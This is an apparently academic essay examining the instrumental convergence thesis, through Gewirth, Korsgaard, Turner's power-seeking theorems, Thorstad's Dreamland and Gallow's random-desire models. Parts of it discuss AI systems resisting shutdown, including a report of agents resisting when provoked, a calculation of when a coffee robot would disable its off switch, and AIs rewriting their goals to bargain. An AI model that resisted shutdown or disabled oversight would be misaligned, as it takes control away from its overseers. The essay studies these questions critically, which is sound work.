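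Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, used Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs step by step, to check whether Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises. They found that it does, once some premises he hadn't stated are added. However, their code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, includes the third step of the argument as an axiom: every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. Isabelle can verify what follows from this axiom, but not whether it is true. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also leave "needs" and "freedom and well-being" undefined, so the proof doesn't establish how much freedom an agent needs, or for how long. And since they let a purpose be any state of affairs, the axiom covers even the purpose of having no freedom or well-being.

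Gewirth calls freedom and well-being the necessary conditions both of an agent's action and of "his successful action in general", but acting requires much less of them than succeeding in general does. A prisoner with a fever has little freedom and little well-being, but he can still write a letter, and the letter may achieve everything he wants. He would need much more of both to succeed at most things people try to do. The small amount that acting requires might be constitutive of action, but the larger amount is a causal requirement for success across many purposes, and an agent need not have many purposes.

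Donald Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, tests the argument on an imaginary man called Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing rituals. Zeke may have no reason to stay alive, even though life seems the most clearly necessary good. He can't perform rituals when dead, but Regan borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams to show why that may not matter to him. Some projects, such as giving our children a good start, give us a reason to stay alive. Others, such as Regan's example of eating at every three-star restaurant in France, matter to us only as long as we are alive anyway. If Baal commands only that his followers worship while they live, Zeke can be completely devoted to him and still not mind dying tomorrow.

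Zeke may not need free choice either. If Baal cares only that certain human bodies make certain movements, Zeke will be content for the priests to steer his body through electrodes in his brain. He may even prefer it, because his own will could weaken. Gewirth could object that Zeke would then no longer be acting. Regan agrees, but points out that Zeke wants the rituals to happen and need not care whether he counts as the one who performs them. How much freedom Zeke needs therefore depends on exactly what he wants. If Baal wanted willing worshippers, Zeke would need whatever freedom that required.

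Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending Gewirth, would answer that we should think of freedom as a general capacity. On this view, Zeke would use the same ability to choose Baal as to choose the rival god Marduk, so he can't need one ability without needing the other. Regan denies that these are the same ability. Beyleveld seems partly right, since Zeke would use the same legs to walk to either god's temple. But if Zeke developed an irresistible compulsion to worship Baal, he would lose his freedom to worship Marduk, while his legs would work as well as before and his goal would be safer. A law permitting only the worship of Baal would suit him just as well.

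Regan's other main case is Joan, who wants to be dead. She can act to bring this about only while she is alive, because acting requires abilities that only the living have. But if she weren't alive, she would already have what she wants. Regan concludes that an agent who values a result need not value everything that acting for it depends on. Joan does need life as a means if she wants her own act to cause her death, because she must then be alive until she has acted.

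Zeke and Joan may be extreme cases. Regan accepts that most people have many purposes and expect to acquire others, so they will want much broader abilities and freedoms than Zeke does. But they don't want to be able to do everything. Training as a dancer, for example, rules out developing many other skills, and a committed dancer doesn't see that as a reason to stop.

### Valuing the capacity to choose

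Christine Korsgaard's argument comes closest to a purely constitutive requirement. She gives it in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures from the early 1990s in the series The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. To have reasons, a person needs a practical identity, which is a description under which she values herself. A psychiatrist, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because that is what a psychiatrist does.
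3. People need some practical identity because they are human, that is, because they are animals who reflect. Their particular roles can therefore give them reasons only if being human matters to them too.
4. So "you must endorse your own humanity if you are to act at all".

Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean, roughly, the capacity to choose one's ends by reasoning. She argues that valuing yourself is what allows anything to count as a reason for you, and that we must value humanity for its own sake. Sharadin describes her conclusion as an instrumental reason to value this capacity, which isn't quite how she puts it. If she is right, every reflective agent values humanity, but it is less clear that they all need some particular means.

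The first step applies only to beings who reflect, so the argument doesn't cover every agent if we count animals as agents. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives the example of an antelope that a lion is about to attack. The antelope knows to run, but doesn't know that she has a reason to run. She runs to get away, without endorsing anything.

A different objection to the move to the fourth step is that a condition of value need not be valuable. Fire engines would be worthless if there were no fires, but that doesn't make fires valuable. Korsgaard reports this objection in 2021 and says she no longer needs the general principle it contradicts. Instead, she argues that we normally show we value people by treating their interests as important. We treat our own interests as important simply because they are ours, and this shows that we value ourselves.

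Some people would reject this description of what they do. Regan imagines a woman whose only basic purpose is to stop the Three Gorges Dam in China because of the environmental damage. She would probably say that the dam matters because of the river, and would matter even if she had never heard of it. Korsgaard would answer that nothing has value until somebody values it. Her argument depends on this claim, which many philosophers dispute.

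Even if the argument succeeds, valuing your capacity to choose doesn't commit you to keeping it. Korsgaard writes of people who would rather die than betray the commitments that make them who they are. Such a person values herself in the way the argument requires, and gives up her life and all her future choices because of it. Later in the lectures, Korsgaard argues that we must also value our animal nature, since our human identity depends on it. That doesn't make survival necessary either, because a person can value her animal nature and still give up her life for those commitments.

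### Agents who would rather not be agents

Korsgaard is a constitutivist, someone who hopes to derive what we ought to do from what acting is. In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) objected to all such theories by imagining a "shmagent", a being as much like an agent as possible except that it lacks whatever makes something an agent. If we tell a shmagent that nobody can act without valuing the capacity to choose, it can reply that it doesn't care whether we call what it does "acting". The rules of chess govern your moves if you are playing, but they don't give you a reason to play. Enoch thinks that we would similarly need a separate reason to be agents.

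Some constitutivists reply that agency is inescapable, since anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent and weighs the answer is already acting as an agent. Matthew Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that philosophers on both sides greatly overestimate Enoch's objection because they misunderstand where agency's requirements get their authority. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

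We can ask whether acting has any requirements without settling Enoch's question of whether those requirements have authority over us. A person who doesn't care about chess still can't play it without taking turns. The shmagent isn't an agent, so it isn't an exception to a claim about all agents.

Enoch's objection does matter for an agent's future. Zeke is an agent now, but he would happily become a shmagent tomorrow if the priests' electrodes worked well enough. Telling him that agency is inescapable wouldn't help. He can't avoid acting while he makes up his mind, but he can decide to stop being an agent. Paakkunainen's reply doesn't rule this out either, since Zeke can have reasons as an agent without having any reason to remain one.

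### How much capacity, and for how long

Every agent, at the moment it acts, must be able to tell one option from another, however badly, and choose one because of where it is likely to lead. This applies to Joan and the antelope as much as to a general planning a war. There can't be a counterexample, because something without this capacity wouldn't be acting for a goal.

Acting can require very little. Someone who can move only her eyelids can still answer a yes-or-no question by blinking, and if giving that answer is her only goal, more strength, money or intelligence would not help her. Omohundro's chess robot needs far more, but only because chess is hard.

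The capacity doesn't have to last either. Suppose a man wants only to have voted in this year's election. Once his ballot is in the box, nothing that happens to him can change whether he achieved his goal. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2001 about minds that can achieve their goals once and for all.

Even an unfinished goal may not require the agent to keep its own abilities, because somebody else may be better placed to do the work. Suppose that the woman who opposes the dam has a 0.2 chance of stopping it if she keeps her savings and campaigns herself, and a 0.5 chance if she gives all her money to an ally with better connections. If she assigns a utility of 1 to stopping the dam and 0 to failing, then

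EU(campaign herself) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

EU(give everything away) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

She should therefore give everything away. She needs her money and freedom only until she has done so, and after that the ally needs them. If the ally dropped out and nobody else would take over, she would need to keep her own means until the campaign ended. But that need would come from her goal and her circumstances, since acting itself requires nothing once the act is done.

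## What it means to say "most goals"

The remaining claim is that some means serve most goals. Since there are infinitely many possible goals, whether this is true can depend on how we count or weight them.

The same problem arises with things much simpler than goals. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides of any length up to a meter. If every length is equally likely, half of the tiles have sides longer than half a meter. If every area is equally likely, three quarters do, because a tile with half-meter sides has an area of a quarter of a square meter. Both assumptions seem to treat all tiles alike. "All goals are equally likely" is ambiguous in the same way.

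### States, rewards and power

The most influential proposal comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards. The model has four parts:

- a finite set of states, each of which is a complete description of the agent's situation
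- a finite set of actions
- a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the present state and the chosen action
- a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the agent cares about the future

A goal in this model is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The agent tries to maximize

R(present state) + γ × R(next state) + γ² × R(the state after that) + …

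If γ is 0.5, a reward loses half its weight with each step of delay. If γ is close to 1, the agent cares mainly about where it will end up.

Imagine a robot standing in a hall. It can switch itself off, or it can enter a corridor that leads to a kitchen and a library. Being off, being in the kitchen and being in the library are all permanent, so these are its three possible end states.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

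POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would expect from state s if it always chose the best action. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off collects the same reward forever, and this reward averages 1/2, so being off has a power of 1/2. A robot in the corridor can choose the better of two rooms, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the corridor has a power of 2/3. A robot in the hall can still choose among all three end states, so its power there is about 3/4 if γ is close to 1.

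These figures depend on the distribution from which we draw the goals. If we knew that the robot was rewarded only for being off, the off state would have as much power as any state can have, because the robot would receive the maximum reward there. So the corridor gives the robot more power than being off does only for some distributions of goals.

### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues get around this by comparing each goal with its permutations, which are the goals we can make by moving the same rewards to different states. Suppose the rewards for the three end states are 3, 2 and 1, and the robot cares only about its reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign them:

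| Off | Kitchen | Library | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Library |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Library |

Switching off is best in two of the six cases, and going into the corridor is best in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same result, so we don't need to know which numbers are likely.

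If we are unsure what the agent's goal is, we can permute a whole probability distribution over goals in the same way. A claim holds for "most" goals if, whatever distribution we start from, at least as many permutations count in its favor as against it. This definition allows ties and narrow majorities, although Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the two sides can't always be tied.

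One of their two main results is about keeping options open. Suppose that, by relabeling states, we can match every course of events that could follow action B with one that could follow action A. Then A offers at least as many options as B. If the agent also has no other route to the states in question, A leads to at least as much power as B for most goals and is at least as likely to be the best action. This holds for every discount rate.

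The robot's choice fails this test. The robot can be off immediately, but it has to go through the corridor before it can settle in a room, so the courses of events don't match. If the robot is so impatient that it cares only about the next step, it compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, and each is equally likely to be higher.

The other result does cover the robot, because it applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. For most goals, such an agent will end up somewhere in a larger set of end states rather than in a smaller set of the same kind, so it will tend to avoid any particular end state if it could reach at least two others. Models of this type usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so for most goals the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

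In Pac-Man, the game ends on one final screen if a ghost catches the player, but a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore best for most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though most of those ways are nothing like the usual score.

The more powerful position isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a position with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly, the less powerful position is optimal for two thirds of goals, because going through the other would be a detour. In a blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alexander Turner gives a more extreme case, in which about 91% of goals favor an option that leaves the agent with no further choices. This case uses a particular discount rate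 and a reward distribution in which high numbers are more common than low ones. It falls outside the theorems' conditions, but it shows that we can't take those conditions for granted.

### Dreamland

The robot avoids shutdown in four cases out of six because there is one way to be off and there are two ways to be on. Suppose we now give it three ways to be off, which differ only in the color of a small light on its back. Five different rewards can be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways. An off state gets the highest reward in 72 of these, or three fifths. With the lights added, most goals favor switching off.

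In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad uses a case of this kind against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it can only carry out harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that going in serves most goals better.

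Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, since we need only build Dreamland and tell the agents about it. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that defenders who make it give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

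The second reply seems right to me to be the better one, and it costs less than Thorstad suggests.

 It does require us to decide which states count as similar. If no goal distinguishes between the colored lights, the three off states act as one, and switching off is best for a third of goals again. If half of all goals care about the lights and half don't, the share is

1/2 × 3/5 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/15

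or about 47%. But someone could also treat the kitchen and the library as near duplicates. That would leave only "off" and "on", each of which would be best for half of all goals.

A defender therefore needs some reason to think that goals distinguish more between ways of being on than between ways of being off. One plausible reason is that many of the goals people worry about concern the outside world, which an active agent can change in many ways, while an agent in Dreamland can change only its count of sheep. But this assumes something about what agents are likely to want, and counting permutations was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

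### From permuted goals to actual agents

Thorstad also objects that permuted goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the goal it has, even though most permutations of that goal would favor something else. He suggests that the count is best understood as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that is willing to be shut down could easily have turned out unwilling, because slightly different training would have given it one of the permuted goals.

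Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a goal that favors robbery, but he was never close to having that goal. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 permutations, 18 of which make some crime the best act. Adding crimes to the list increases the share of permutations that favor crime without making Thorstad more likely to become a criminal.

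Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that weighting every permutation equally is a choice, and that some permutations are more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

This suggests the best reply to Thorstad, which is that the count measures how much the designers have to get right. A combination lock with 1,000 settings has 999 that won't open it, so a stranger will probably fail. We can't use that number to predict what the owner will dial, because the owner knows the combination. If designers have little control over what a system ends up wanting, they are like the stranger, and the large number of goals that favor avoiding shutdown is a reason to worry. Thorstad is more like the owner, because his upbringing taught him a great deal about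 how to treat old ladies.

A commenter on *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a post about how to state the risks from AI, asks why it matters that an AI's goal isn't a random draw from all possible goals. The share of goals that favor something is a good guide to an AI's behavior only if the process that produces the AI's goal resembles such a draw in the relevant respects. The lock example works because the stranger knows nothing about the combination, whereas someone who knew the first two digits would have a far better chance of opening it.

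### Goals about whole histories

In Turner's model, each state has a reward, and rewards add up over time. Many goals don't have this structure. Someone who wants to visit every country exactly once cares about the whole course of their life, and no sum of rewards for being in particular countries can represent that goal.

Whether there is any convergence can depend on what we let such goals be about. Suppose a robot's program sends a command, "left" or "right", at each of three steps. If the first is "left", the motors disconnect and the later commands have no effect. If the first is "right", the motors keep working, and the remaining two commands can produce four different sequences of movement.

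If goals concern only how the robot moves, there are five possible histories, and the robot moves in four of them. When five different numbers are assigned to these histories at random, keeping the motors is best four times out of five. If goals also concern which commands the program sends, there are eight histories, four for each possible first command. Keeping the motors is then best only half the time, so it is no longer best for most goals.

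The argument for convergence starts from the assumption that a mind could want almost anything, so excluding odd goals means giving up part of that assumption. This holds even for a very odd goal, such as caring which commands one sends to disconnected motors. Deciding whether to count such goals is the same choice between coarse and fine outcomes, applied to a whole sequence of acts.

### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

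Gallow uses probabilities in place of permutations. He models the desires of Sia, his imaginary superintelligence, by assigning a number to each "world", meaning each complete way that things could turn out. We don't know the numbers, so we treat them as random. He calls her desires "randomly sampled" if they meet three conditions:

- We expect her to like every world equally. Gallow writes μ for this shared expected value.
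- Her liking for a world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow's Proposition 3 is that, under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for any two acts A and B in a one-off decision. His proof is somewhat technical, but the result follows from a symmetry. Every set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world that was 2 above μ is 2 below it, and so on. The two are equally likely, and if one favors A, the other favors B.

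This applies to acquiring resources as much as to any other act, but it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because acts that are equally likely to win each comparison may not be equally likely to be best overall. Suppose the robot in the hall picks one of three complete plans: switch off, go to the kitchen or go to the library. It is as likely to prefer switching off to the kitchen as the other way round, and the same is true of the library. Yet two of the three plans begin by going into the corridor, so the corridor is the right first step two thirds of the time.

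A reader of Gallow's draft paper made this objection with a larger example. Imagine an agent that can either make a million small changes to the world or first improve its technology and then make 999,999 bigger ones. Of any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but nearly all the best plans might still begin with improving technology. Gallow answered that two effects pull in opposite directions. An early step that opens up more choices has an advantage because more plans begin with it, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in this example.

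### Leaving less to chance

Gallow's reason for thinking that chance matters is Proposition 4. It assumes that how much Sia likes each world is drawn from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), and that outcomes are fine-grained enough that no two acts can lead to the same world. Under these assumptions, an act is more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance.

To see why, compare an act that is certain to lead to one world with an act that could lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability. Sia might love or hate the single world. Among 100 worlds she will probably like some and dislike others, so the average will be close to μ. More exactly, if σ is the standard deviation of her liking for a single world, then the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

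σ × √(sum over worlds of P(world, given the act)²)

The standard deviation of expected utility is σ for the act whose result is certain and σ/10 for the act with 100 possible results. The act with the certain result is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst one available.

The effect is often small. Suppose Sia has three acts. One is certain to lead to a particular world, and each of the other two could lead to either of two equally likely worlds. The certain act is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%. If each of the other two acts could instead lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds, the figures are about 48% and 26%.

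By Proposition 5, if outcomes are fine and desires are sampled randomly, each of n available acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one Sia chooses, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This is because an act has a 1/2 chance of beating each of its n − 1 rivals, and an act that beats one rival is probably a good act and so more likely to beat the rest. The minimum soon becomes too low to tell us much, falling to about 0.2% with ten acts.

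Gallow doubts that Proposition 4 supports Bostrom's list. An agent that enhances its own intelligence may not know what it will choose afterwards, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance. He also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

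A further problem is that how much an act leaves to chance depends on how finely we divide up the worlds. Suppose the robot is certain to reach the kitchen if it tries. If we also distinguish between four equally likely kinds of weather, the same act has four possible results, and the standard deviation of its expected utility falls by half. Dividing an end state into several that chance decides between makes it less likely to be best, because the good and bad versions average out. In Dreamland, dividing an end state made it more likely to be best, because the agent could pick its favorite version.

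### Valuing similar worlds similarly

Much of this trouble comes from Gallow's third condition, which treats the value an agent places on a world with a million paperclips as independent of the value it places on a world with a million and one. Readers of his draft objected that an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. One suggested a Gaussian process, a kind of probability distribution in which similar worlds tend to have similar values.

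Proposition 3 would still hold under this change. If every world still has the same expected value, a set of desires and its mirror image are still equally likely, and the mirror-image argument doesn't require different worlds to be independent.

Proposition 5 would not hold if Sia valued each extra paperclip by the same amount, positive or negative. Suppose three acts would produce 10, 20 and 30 paperclips. She would choose 30 if she liked paperclips and 10 if she disliked them, but never 20, although Proposition 5 gives that act at least a 25% chance. Proposition 4 would change too, because if Sia didn't care about the weather, the four versions of the robot's trip to the kitchen would have the same value and no longer average out.

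Valuing similar worlds similarly also deals with the colored lights, but it requires a standard of similarity. To an agent that cares only about paperclips, two worlds with the same number of paperclips are alike even if only one of them has people in it, while to us they are very different. So we can't choose a standard of similarity without assuming something about what the agent cares about.

Gallow asked critics of his distribution which one they would use instead. He said he had chosen the most natural one he could think of, trying to be charitable to the convergence thesis and to read it in light of the orthogonality thesis. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that most goals favor seeking power, since the claim means little without a distribution. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't support Gallow's distribution either, because it is about which goals are possible, not how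 likely each one is.

Real goals may well be unevenly distributed, since people are much more likely to build a machine that makes paperclips than one that destroys them. If 90% of the machines that care about paperclips want more and 10% want fewer, an act whose only effect is to increase the supply serves the goals of 90% of them, and Proposition 3 no longer holds.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

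One way to allow for lopsidedness is to give simple goals more weight than complicated ones. We could write each goal as a computer program and measure its length in bits, the zeros and ones that make it up. A goal that takes n bits gets a weight proportional to 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. With a suitable code, the weights of infinitely many goals add up to a finite total, so we can speak of "most" goals.

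Giving shorter goals more weight might favor convergence, but some short goals require few resources or none. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, and an agent that follows it can always use more resources. "Make 4,817 paperclips by Friday without disturbing anyone" is longer and requires much less. But "do nothing" and "make a paperclip" are shorter than either.

The weights also depend on the programming language. Suppose the robot has one of three goals: to be off, to be in the kitchen or to be in the library. If the language needs 3 bits to express the first goal and 5 bits for each of the others, the weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, so the robot has a 2/3 chance of wanting to be off. A language with short words for rooms might need 5 bits for being off and 3 for each room. The weights are then 1/32, 1/8 and 1/8, and the chance falls to 1/9.

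Computer scientists have proved that the shortest programs for a task in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the task is. This makes the choice of language fairly unimportant for comparing very long programs. The choice matters more for weighting goals, because a difference of 10 bits changes a goal's weight by a factor of 1,024.

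### Weighting goals by what training produces

A commenter on Gallow's draft thinks the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often the methods people actually use to train AI systems would produce them. This weighting also matters most for prediction. It is very hard to work out, but we can see how it might change the result.

Suppose that training has taught the robot to prefer being off to being in the kitchen, and that the library was locked throughout training. Three of the six permutations in the table fit this training: the two in which being off has a reward of 3, and the one in which the library has 3, being off has 2 and the kitchen has 1. If these three are equally likely, switching off is best in two cases out of three, up from one in three before training.

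Now suppose there are eight locked rooms, so that the robot has ten possible end states. Training rules out half of the permutations, and switching off is best in 2/10 of those that remain. So when somebody unlocks the doors, the robot has an 80% chance of preferring some room to being off, although it behaved perfectly during training. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made an argument of this kind in 2023. They showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent whose goal fits the rewards it received in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

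The 80% figure assumes that we can infer nothing from training about the robot's attitude to rooms it has never entered. If it has learned something general, such as to prefer being off to being in any room, it will switch off however many doors we unlock. Thorstad expects capable systems to generalize in this better way, because they learn from a vast range of human writing. He told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than the literal instruction, though weaker evidence than good behavior in a real case would be.

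Turner now doubts that we can learn much about trained systems from his early theorems. In a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023, he called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint is that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In the theorems, the agent tries to maximize the reward function. In actual training, rewards change how a system behaves, but the system needn't end up pursuing rewards or the things that earned them. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that training produces.

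The same note recommends later work that treats rewards more realistically. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents make the best possible choices. It examines whether various decision-makers, including some that choose at random and some that learn from experience, are "retargetable", which roughly means that we can redirect them from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the rewards used in training. If a decision-maker is retargetable and many more outcomes involve staying on than shutting down, then most settings will lead it to stay on. This argument doesn't require the system to want its rewards. However, it gives every setting equal weight, whereas engineers choose their settings deliberately and change them when they don't like the results.

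## The proposed universal means, tested one by one

How many goals a means serves depends on how we weight the goals. But we don't need weights to go through Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists and ask what must be true of a goal, and of the agent's situation, for each item to help.

### Self-preservation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for self-preservation by pointing out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot whose goal is to bring coffee has a reason to keep people from switching it off before it gets back, even if nobody gave it a wish to live. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives a similar explanation for why AI agents have resisted shutdown when researchers provoked them to. Chin attributes the resistance to the pursuit of goals with tools and some awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct.

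Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the condition for a machine that wants paperclips. It has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that its destruction would leave fewer paperclips in the universe. That makes survival valuable to the machine, but protecting it also has a price. Suppose Russell's robot has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on and no chance if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. If it ignores the switch, its chance of success is

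0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Disabling the switch would remove the danger but would take time, and there is some probability d that the coffee shop would close first. The chance of success would then be (1 − d) × 0.9, which is higher than 0.81 only if d is below 10%. If the owner had only a 1% chance of using the switch, d would have to be below 1%, so a robot that is unlikely to be switched off has little reason to disable its switch.

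A coffee-delivery robot has no reason to survive once the coffee is on the table, unless its goal also covers tomorrow's coffee. If it can succeed either by delivering the coffee or by stopping when its owner tells it to, it loses nothing by obeying an order to stop. If the owner wants to scrap the robot and use its parts for a new model with a 97% chance of success, a robot whose only goal is to get the coffee delivered should help with the dismantling. It should object only if its goal is to bring the coffee itself.

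Gallow also describes a case in which Sia, his superintelligence with randomly drawn desires, can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she survives roulette, she faces the same choice again. Suppose she picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with roulette, so Gallow concludes that, all else equal, she is much more likely to play. Even with at most two rounds of roulette, she plays about 64% of the time, assuming that the strength of her desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve.

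This calculation assumes that she is no less likely to love a world in which she died in the first round than one in which she survived. A defender of self-preservation would reject that assumption because most goals people think of require somebody to keep working on them, so worlds without the worker should tend to satisfy those goals less. But this objection depends on what agents are likely to want and who else would do the work, and it doesn't follow from rational choice alone.

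### Keeping one's goals

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument for expecting agents to preserve their final goals. If an agent cares only about maximizing its utility function, and is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function, it will never choose that action, because afterwards it would no longer be maximizing the original function.

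The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Imagine a machine that wants paperclips and can make ten a day for two days. If it rewrites its goal on the first evening to want cakes, it will bake ten cakes on the second day. Judged by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and rewriting it scores 10, so the machine keeps it. A machine that instead judged each day by the goal it had that day would score 20 either way, and it could score higher by adopting a goal that takes no effort to meet, such as the strongest possible desire for the sky to be above the ground. A machine that looked only one day ahead would score 10 either way, so it would have no reason to keep its goal or to change it.

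In a 2016 formal analysis, Tom Everitt and colleagues found that agents resist changes to their utility functions if they evaluate the future with their current function, but choose to modify themselves if they evaluate it with whatever function they will have later.

Gallow reaches a version of goal preservation without assuming anything about what Sia wants. She first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. The new desires would certainly make her choose a. So there are three outcomes she could bring about:

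- keep her desires and take a
- keep her desires and take b
- change her desires and take a

If we draw her liking for each of the three outcomes independently from the same distribution, each has a 1/3 chance of being her favorite. She can reach two of them by keeping her desires, so keeping them is best two times in three. If she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires is never worse, because she can get a either way but can get b only by keeping them.

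Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he claims only that keeping desires is more likely than changing them "in a great many decisions". The two-thirds figure depends, again, on whether we use coarse or fine outcomes. Suppose Sia could choose among three operations on her desires, each of which would make her take a, and that she might care which operation she had. There would then be five outcomes, two from keeping her desires and three from changing them, so changing them would be best three times in five. If she cares only about the prize, the extra operations make no difference.

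An agent that judges the future by its present goal can also have reason to change that goal, as in Gallow's case of the two buttons, each of which makes Sia want to press the other. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström described a more realistic reason in 2020, arguing that an advanced AI might modify its utility function to get better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail.

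Suppose a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can make 50 alone. A neighbor could lend it equipment now in return for some steel later. With the equipment, the machine could make 100 paperclips, or 80 if it also handed over the steel. Once it had the equipment, it would therefore have reason to keep the steel. A neighbor who can read its program sees this and refuses to lend. If the machine first rewrites its goal so that it cares most about keeping its promise, the neighbor lends the equipment and the machine makes 80 paperclips, which is better by its original goal than the 50 it could make alone.

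Changing its goals helps the machine only if other agents can at least partly observe those goals and react to them. A binding contract would achieve the same thing without any change of goal, if the machine could sign one. Miller and his coauthors thought that advanced AIs in very competitive environments might even end up with nearly the same utility function, the one with the best effect on other agents. The AIs would then have converged on a goal by giving up the goals they started with.

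Bostrom mentions a more mundane exception, in which an agent may do better to delete part of its goal because storing that part uses a lot of resources and the part will hardly ever affect a decision.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, attack goal preservation itself. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Since the instrumental convergence thesis is about means, they argue, its defenders can use only means-rationality. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

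1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means that its goals need. It doesn't require the agent to have any particular goal.
2. An agent therefore violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
3. As long as an agent has a goal, it has not yet failed at it by giving it up. After it gives the goal up, any failure concerns a goal that it no longer has.
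4. So an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby violate means-rationality.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and stop painting. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and does nothing on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. In their view, she is never instrumentally irrational.

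Their critics answer that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue then, and can see that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Selling her only brush that evening would also be irrational, even though the wall would be left unfinished only later.

Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack a means you will need. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because you then fail to achieve the goal only once you no longer have it. The critics reply that someone is irrational when she doesn't take a means she can see is necessary, not when she fails to achieve a goal, since bad luck can cause that too. By that test, the button case is irrational for the same reason as the brush case.

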